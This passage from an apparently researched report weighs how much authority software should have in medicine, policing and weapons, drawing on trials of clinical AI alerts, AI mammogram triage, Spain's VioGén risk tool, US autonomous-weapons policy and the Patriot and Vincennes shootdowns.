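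The block probably prevented fewer than 85 dangerous combinations, though. In the second group, a pharmacist's call could still have changed an order after the ten minutes had passed, and the trial's main measure would not have counted that change. If the block prevented only 20, the first threshold rises to 2%. The rate of delays is also uncertain. With only four cases, the true rate could easily be twice or half as high. The main result was about orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm. Stopping was still reasonable, because the hospitals already had a way to catch the combination without blocking anyone.

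Even a warning that doctors can dismiss may have this kind of side effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten heart-surgery patients' courses of preventive antibiotics, surgical wound infections rose.

### An assistant that interrupts but doesn't block

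Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a softer design at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The company's AI Consult software uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes as the visit proceeds. It responds in one of three colours:

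- Green means that it has found no problem.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer may open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger. A window interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may then continue without changing anything.

An earlier version had waited for officers to ask for help, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Independent doctors, who didn't know which officers had it, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that followed more than 9,000 of the chain's patients. The first two rows of the table are estimates based on the reductions Korom and colleagues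 reported.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 study** | | |
| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| **Later trial** | | |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Patient died or went into hospital | 0.4% | 0.3% |

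Only the first two differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Doctors found fewer errors in the records, but neither study detected a clear improvement in patients' health. One reason may be that most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway. Another possible reason is that some of the improvement was in note-taking, since the doctors saw only the written records and officers with the software wrote longer notes. OpenAI funded the 2025 study and helped to analyse it.

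The evidence on serious errors is limited. In visits with at least one relevant red alert, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5%, about twice the overall reduction. But the margins of error overlap, and there was no obvious pattern when doctors rather than the software rated the severity of cases. The later trial recorded only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. Its researchers reported that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

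At first, officers often ignored even the red alerts. In 35% to 40% of visits, the software's last response on some part of the case was still red, about the same as for officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff and showed each officer how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% for officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% for the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The software remained advisory, but an employer that tracks how often people ignore it gives it more authority than its design suggests.

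Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed during the 2025 study. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer couldn't see the red alerts the software produced in the background. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen. The software recommended oxygen, but this was in the early weeks, when red alerts didn't always appear properly, and it isn't clear whether the officer saw them. The reviewers thought following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. A hard stop might have helped the infant, because an officer is less likely to miss a blocked order than a message.

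### When the advice is wrong

If officers had been required to follow every red alert, they would have had to follow some bad advice as well as good. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232.

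Officers must have ignored at least 150 good alerts, even if they also ignored every neutral and bad one. The panel considered 72% of the officers' responses unjustified. Blocking would have made good advice harder to ignore, but it would also have caused up to 42 bad blocks per thousand. As in Philadelphia, whether blocking is worthwhile depends on what the bad advice would have done to those patients.

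Several experiments cast doubt on the usual argument for letting doctors dismiss a warning, which is that they will recognise the bad ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

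Doctors who received the unaltered suggestions got the main diagnosis wrong in 9.5% of cases, compared with 23.9% for those who received the flawed set. The flawed set included three cases with sound advice. If the doctors who received it did as well as the others on the sound cases, they were wrong on about 38% of the cases with planted errors. Every doctor had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it.

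*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms. The errors in these diagnoses were the model's own.

| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
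|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |

For the ranked list, the last column shows how often the radiologist chose the top diagnosis. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but radiologists still followed almost a third of the wrong diagnoses.

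Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than they were unaided. Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the 2023 mammogram study, a wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

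These participants faced written cases or simulated tools, often with far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic. The figures still weaken the contrast between advice and a hard stop, because doctors sometimes obey a bad warning even when they may dismiss it. A doctor facing a hard stop can at least tell that the machine has intervened and ask somebody to lift it.

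### Limiting the harm from a block

A hospital that wants hard stops can start with very few. The best candidates are orders that almost no patient needs and that have a safe alternative. Philadelphia's block covered only one pair of drugs, but even that was too broad. As HealthExec describes it, the built-in exception was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, so a doctor treating a patient who already had the infection would have had to phone the pharmacist.

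A hard stop may be safer when it requires missing information than when it blocks a treatment. Penda set its software to give a red alert when an officer hadn't recorded vital signs such as temperature. If a hard stop made the officer measure a baby's oxygen level before prescribing, an unnecessary block would usually delay treatment by a minute or two. It should still not apply in an emergency, when even that delay could harm the patient.

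Doctors also need a quick way to get a second opinion. In Philadelphia, clinicians had to seek one themselves just after the software had interrupted them. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, attributes the delays to distracted prescribers and recommends contacting the pharmacy immediately, though it doesn't say how it knows the cause. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, so treatment no longer depends on the doctor remembering to follow up.

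The acceptable wait depends on the drug. Warfarin takes days to reach its full effect, so an hour's delay does little harm, but a three-day delay may matter a great deal. For a drug a patient needs urgently, the hospital could release the first dose if no pharmacist answers within a few minutes.

The second opinion should come after the doctor has formed a view but before anyone acts on it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making their own judgement. Penda found that a warning can also come too late. It had considered checking each case when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The software now checks each part of the record as soon as the officer finishes it.

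Finally, the hospital should record each time the software blocks an order and each time a doctor overrides a warning. A warning that doctors keep overriding for good reasons shouldn't be a hard stop. If one doctor keeps overriding sound warnings, a supervisor can find out why.

Order records alone can't show whether a hard stop harms patients, because an order that a doctor gives up on looks like a success. The graded hospital would have recorded the same 100% compliance if some of those patients had needed both drugs. In Philadelphia, the ethics board had made the researchers look for harm, which is how they found the four patients whose treatment was delayed. A hospital with a hard stop could also look for harm by having a pharmacist check, a day after each blocked order, whether the patient has received the treatment they need.

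## Can minor cases be safely separated out in advance?

A hard stop can only block orders that the software has classed as dangerous. Both designs for machine authority need a classification like this, because somebody has to know how serious a case is before deciding how much authority the machine should have.

Sometimes they can, because a parking fine is minor and a murder charge is grave no matter who receives it. But often the severity depends on a fact that nobody knows yet. A radiologist can't pick out the serious mammograms (breast X-rays) without reading them, because a scan is serious if it shows the tumour she is looking for. Calling such a case minor is itself a judgement, and a machine usually makes it. Software grades scans and drug interactions, a Spanish police program grades the danger from violent partners, and the Israeli army reportedly ranked targets in Gaza by importance.

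In these systems, a low risk score means that cancer is less likely, not that the stakes are lower. A missed cancer does as much harm to a woman with a low score as to one with a high score. When the score is wrong, a serious case goes into the group that gets the least scrutiny. Abstention rules have the same weakness, because a program that is confident but wrong won't abstain.

### Thirty cancers in the wrong group

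Suppose 100,000 women go for screening and 600 of them have breast cancer. A program labels 70,000 of the women low risk, wrongly including 5% of those with cancer.

| Group | Women | With cancer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 70,000 | 30 | 1 in 2,333 |
| Everyone else | 30,000 | 570 | 1 in 53 |
| All | 100,000 | 600 | 1 in 167 |

Of all the women screened, 99.4% are free of cancer, so the program's 99.96% accuracy on those it classifies as low risk is less impressive than it sounds. If no radiologist reads the low-risk scans, 30 women with cancer will be told they don't have it.

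Human readers miss far more than that. In a Swedish trial, pairs of radiologists found 73.8% of the cancers, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). At that rate they would miss about 157 of the 600. The detection rate depends on how long researchers wait for cancers to surface. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study with 39 months of follow-up, reports that the first radiologist to read each scan caught only 43.7% of cancers and Google's program caught 54.1%.

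Many of the missed tumours were probably invisible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the scans of 119 Swiss women whose cancer appeared after a normal result. The radiologists found signs of cancer on 37 of the scans, or 31%. At that rate, people could have caught about 49 of the 157 missed tumours.

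If the program cleared the low-risk group, it would miss the 30 cancers there, and radiologists would still miss others in the scans they read, so the 30 can't be compared directly with the 157. If radiologists find 73.8% of cancers in either group, leaving the low-risk scans unread means missing 22 cancers they would have caught, and total misses rise from 157 to 179. To break even, they would have to find 22 more among the other 30,000 women, raising their detection rate there from about 74% to 78%. They might manage it, since they would have more time for each scan and cancer would be three times as common in the scans they read.

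In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this calculation with 114,229 real mammograms from one American institution. Of these, 864 came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. They used Mirai, a free program that estimates cancer risk, and tried two cut-offs.

| | Cautious cut-off | Bold cut-off |
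|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among the unread scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Needless recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The scans Mirai set aside included about 6% of the cancers when it set aside a third of all scans, and 26% when it set aside three-quarters, so the 5% in the invented example is optimistic for this program. Other programs may sort better, and Bernstein and colleagues chose Mirai to illustrate a method, not to recommend it.

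They also considered how much of the loss radiologists could make up by reading the remaining scans better. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in those scans, there would be no net increase in missed cancers with the cautious cut-off, but still 121 more with the bold one, though nobody knows whether 30% is realistic.

Compared with the cautious cut-off, the bold one spares another 3,359 women a needless recall but misses another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or about 30 needless recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 30 times as bad as a needless recall would need another reason to choose the bold cut-off, such as a shortage of radiologists.

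### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly divided 105,934 women in southwest Sweden into two groups in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious spots, after first looking without them.

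The program's output therefore determined how many people read a scan but was only advisory on whether to recall the woman. The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

| | AI-sorted | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
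| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that surfaced before the next screening | 82 | 93 |

The last row, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, matters most for serious error because it covers *interval cancers*. These are diagnosed between screenings and tend to be more aggressive than the cancers screening finds. The AI-sorted group had 12% fewer, but ReachMD gives a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-sorted screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They succeeded, but they didn't show that it reduces them.

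Sorting also can't explain the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because having fewer people look at a scan doesn't by itself reveal more tumours. The gain more likely came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw, which the trial tested together with the sorting.

It would be a mistake to cite MASAI as proof that nobody needs to read low-risk scans, because a radiologist read every one of them. An earlier report on the trial's first 80,000 women does give some idea of what those readings were worth. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, break down the AI-sorted group by score:

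| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Leaving the lowest-scoring group unread would have eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found. Six is a minimum, so this trade-off may not be as good as it looks. The radiologists knew that these scans had low scores. The researchers expected this to make them recall fewer healthy women, but it could also have made them overlook a tumour.

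The count also leaves out interval cancers, which the program is much worse at spotting in advance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in Sweden gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening but to only 45% of those that surfaced later. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did not change the second. Some of the remaining interval cancers will have scored 8 or 9, so not all of them were in the low-risk group. Still, the program tends to fail on the same tumours as radiologists do, which makes it a weaker safeguard than its overall record suggests.

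A later Spanish study did test leaving low-risk scans unread. As Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI system Transpara classified the low-risk scans of 31,301 women as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers ran ordinary double reading alongside for comparison. The AI method cut the radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, so each extra cancer came with about six extra false alarms.

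In September 2026, the company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report normal mammograms without a radiologist's review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, a program made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it classifies the patient as healthy with high confidence, and leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes ChestLink's European certificate as the first for a fully autonomous imaging program.

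In this decreasing-authority design, the program's output is binding only when it classifies an X-ray as normal, which is where its mistakes do the most harm. A patient whose X-ray is wrongly classified as normal may go home with an undetected tumour, while a wrong "abnormal" result only wastes a minute of a radiologist's time. The design is therefore safe only if the program's "normal" results are almost never wrong.

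AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study in which the AI system ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 of them, but only 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, or about one in every 655 X-rays cleared. At that rate, a busy hospital would still regularly have significant misses.

Radiologists also miss things, and by one comparison they miss much more. In the Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a program flagged 616 of 617 X-rays with critical findings, while radiologists' ordinary reports picked up 558 of 597. The program missed so few because it cleared X-rays very cautiously. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. A hospital that insists on so few misses will save little work by using the program.

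### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

An organisation can define minor cases by a written list instead of having a machine estimate each person's risk. Utah did this in January 2026, when it approved a 12-month pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that the pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and that doctors review the software's output for the first 250 patients. The pilot excludes high-risk drugs, and the software passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

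Anyone can check a list of drugs in advance, but the danger may depend on the patient's condition. Some common blood-pressure tablets can harm a developing baby, so an ordinary renewal becomes a serious decision if the patient is now pregnant. In May the state's AI office considered whether to require access to each patient's health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of access with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription.

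Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 99% and 91% figures measure different things. The other 9% of recommendations were not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor who disagreed may only have wanted a blood test first.

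The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. They were still checking the software's work, so these results don't show what happens when it renews prescriptions alone. A review of 250 patients also can't rule out rare disasters. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the hospital's 60 severe cases.

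### Women whom the police rated low risk

Spain has sorted serious cases by machine for much longer. Its police have used VioGén, a program for domestic violence cases, since 2007. When a woman reports abuse, an officer asks her a series of questions, and the program uses her answers to assign a risk level, from negligible to extreme, which helps determine what protection she gets.

In 2022, the VioGén algorithm rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband left jail the next day and killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* records that 247 women have been killed since 2007 after VioGén assessed them, and that 55 of the 98 victims in one review had been rated negligible or low risk. A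 later ABC News report puts the total killed at 274.

A program can be useful even if more than half of the deaths occur in its lowest-risk groups, because those groups may contain most of the women. Suppose 85% of the women had a negligible or low rating. With 55 of the 98 deaths among them, each woman's risk of being killed would still be less than a quarter of the risk to a woman with a higher rating. The gap could be even wider without police protection, which presumably saves some of the women with higher ratings. The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

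The deaths do show that the risk to women rated "low" was still too high to justify doing nothing. About 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported further harm, according to Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024).

A rating can also affect decisions it was never meant for. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a court to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk low. Seven months later the father killed both girls while they were staying with him.

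### A rating that officers can only raise

Officers who distrust a VioGén rating can raise it by hand, but The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) mentions no power to lower it. This one-way override works like the gas company's rule of sending a crew whenever either the dispatcher or the program calls for one, so an officer's misjudgement can't take away protection that the program would have given a woman.

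The drawback is that officers can only raise ratings, and the police have limited hours. Suppose a unit has time to watch over 100 women closely and the program flags exactly 100. If officers add 20 more, each woman gets a sixth less of the unit's time, including the women in the greatest danger. Officers could avoid this if they were also allowed to take 20 women off the list. But they would sometimes be wrong about who was safe, and clinicians who depart from formulas make that kind of mistake fairly often. A one-way override makes sense if the police can find the extra hours, or if officers are much worse at spotting false alarms than at spotting misses.

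In practice, officers rarely used the power. The auditing group Eticas, working from limited data, found that officers kept the program's rating 95% of the time. Some of this agreement is surely genuine, as it was with the police in Durham. But an officer who keeps the rating can point to it if the woman is attacked, much as a bail judge can point to a recommendation. Raising the rating removes that defense and makes more work.

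The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after officials faced questions about whether it worked, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### Looking for mistakes in the low-risk group

An organisation that leaves its low-risk cases alone could check a random sample of them, but serious mistakes are so rare that a small sample will usually miss them. In the screening example, 30 of the 70,000 low-risk women have cancer. If a radiologist reads 1,000 of those scans at random, there is a 65% chance that the sample contains no cancer. For a 95% chance of including at least one, she would have to read about 7,000 scans, a tenth of the group, and she might still not spot the tumour.

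The organisers of a screening programme can instead wait for the missed cancers to surface, as the Swedish researchers did, but that takes years. They can also concentrate on scans just below the cut-off, where cancers are likely to be more common. That will catch errors where the software was unsure, but not those where it was confident.

People in the low-risk group may have noticed symptoms that the program doesn't take into account. Swedish radiologists also recalled women who reported symptoms such as a lump, if the scan couldn't safely rule out cancer. Among women whose scans scored below 10, such reports led to 114 of 440 recalls, compared with 11 of 416 among those whose scans scored 10. Lång and colleagues don't report how many of the 114 had cancer. But asking each woman about symptoms takes almost no effort, and a screening service could keep doing it even if no radiologist read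 her scan.

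## Which weapons decisions are left to machines?

A screening service can ask a woman to come back if it doubts a result, but an air-defence crew that doubts its radar screen may have no safe choice, because waiting could let an attacker kill the crew and firing could kill the passengers of an airliner. The US Navy made both mistakes in the Persian Gulf within 14 months. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* held fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The ship had a gun that could have fired at the missiles automatically, but it was on standby. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

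A rule that a person must always decide when lives are at stake would prevent some deaths and cause others. Armed forces let machines make some lethal decisions and keep others for people, and the main arguments are about which decisions machines should make.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the target, regardless of how advanced the software is.

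| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Choose each target or "specific target group" | A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an attack | A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Decide when and where to launch it | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives on them |

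A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, but its selection of whom to attack is only advisory, whereas in the other two classes of weapon that selection is binding.

These classes are less clear in practice. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it isn't clear that a person still selected the targets. A weapon's class can also depend more on the orders governing its use than on its engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive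 said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack.

For every class, the directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Judgement also doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to use an autonomous weapon may meet the standard even if nobody approves the individual shots. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. (The 2023 version even dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it defines an operator as a person.)

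This flexibility is reasonable because a crew facing a missile may have seconds to decide, while a staff planning an air raid may have days. But without a stated minimum, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

### The senior review and its exemptions

The directive has a more definite safeguard for autonomous weapons, which is a review by senior officials. It works in three steps:

1. Before full development begins, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The design must also take account of risks to bystanders.
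2. The military tests the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it.
3. Before anyone may use it in operations, senior officials examine the test results, the training and the legal advice.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress. Experts told Breaking Defense, a news site, that the 2023 version made the review easier to follow without adding major new limits.

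Under the directive, reviewers can allow an "acceptable" level of unintended attacks rather than insist on the lowest possible risk, because the weapon must still be able to do its job. A weapon that never fired would pose no risk of hitting an airliner, but it couldn't stop a missile.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This is a military example of Inagaki's time window. The weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people.

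That limit protects people less than it might seem to, because an aircraft with people inside is still equipment. Urgency also can't explain every exemption, since another one covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is neither fast nor large. Such a weapon may kill a pilot if it fires too soon, whereas the military loses only a drone if it fires too late. The argument that there is no time to ask a person is much weaker when nobody would die because of the delay.

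### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule.

The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. A revision may exist without the public knowing, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify only the defence committees in Congress of any change, within 30 days.

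The memorandum shows that the administration wants faster adoption of AI, with fewer bureaucratic barriers, under the existing chain of command. Another Pentagon policy requires companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any such system in an autonomous weapon.

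In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the senior review into law. The draft also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which it would need in order to estimate error rates.

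Rules like these depend on people to test and monitor the weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds.

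Before the update was due, the Office of Senator Gallego published a list of questions for the defense secretary, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops. The US Army had faced that problem in 2003.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground. Its computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. A crew can approve each launch or set the system to fire automatically.

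On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet on its way back to base and killed both airmen. A British military inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, pieced together what had happened:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, had probably failed.
- As the jet descended, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have.
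- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had little access to the wider picture of what was in the air.
- The crew believed that the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide.

The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited a little longer, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

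The computer made the first mistake, and the crew who were supposed to catch it accepted it. Its output was advisory, so they could have refused it, but they lacked the information and time to decide well. Blaming them alone would misplace the blame in the way Elish describes.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode and fired after the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready, although nobody had ordered a launch. The people involved didn't know that making the launchers ready was, in effect, the decision to fire.

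In a report summary released in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's design suited heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, apparently with success each time, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft).

A small error rate can be dangerous when friendly aircraft are far more common than missiles. Suppose the computer recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile. It will raise about 17 alarms, eight of them caused by friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, friendly aircraft would cause fewer than 1% of the alarms. Automatic fire could therefore be sensible in the second war but reckless in the first, even though the machine and the harm from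 each mistake are the same.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, better displays and better training. It also criticised the electronic identification of friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between units. More human control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because a human crew approved the shot.

### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data from Aegis, a system that combined radar tracking with control of the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the crew fired two missiles at the airliner.

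Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which could compare the crew's memories with the ship's recordings. The recordings showed that the plane climbed steadily after take-off and sent out a civilian identification code. But crew members had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and in the final minutes the captain heard that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led people to distort the data without realising it.

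The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft hadn't answered the ship's warnings, which its pilots may not have heard or recognised as meant for them. An inquiry by the UN's civil aviation agency found that American warships in the area could listen to the distress channel but not to ordinary air traffic control frequencies. The captain of a nearby frigate with less advanced equipment, the USS *Sides*, had watched the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was no threat.

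Aegis had measured the aircraft's height correctly, but it had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and people had to interpret the reading. The correct measurement therefore doesn't show that the computer should have made the decision. Nobody can say whether a fully automatic mode would have held fire, because that would have depended on the rules someone had entered for unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship.

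The display was also poor. The large screens didn't show an aircraft's height, so a crew member had to read it off a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. In his review of the inquiry, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended considering a display that would show "ascending" or "descending" directly. This change wouldn't give the machine more authority, but it might have corrected the captain's most dangerous belief.

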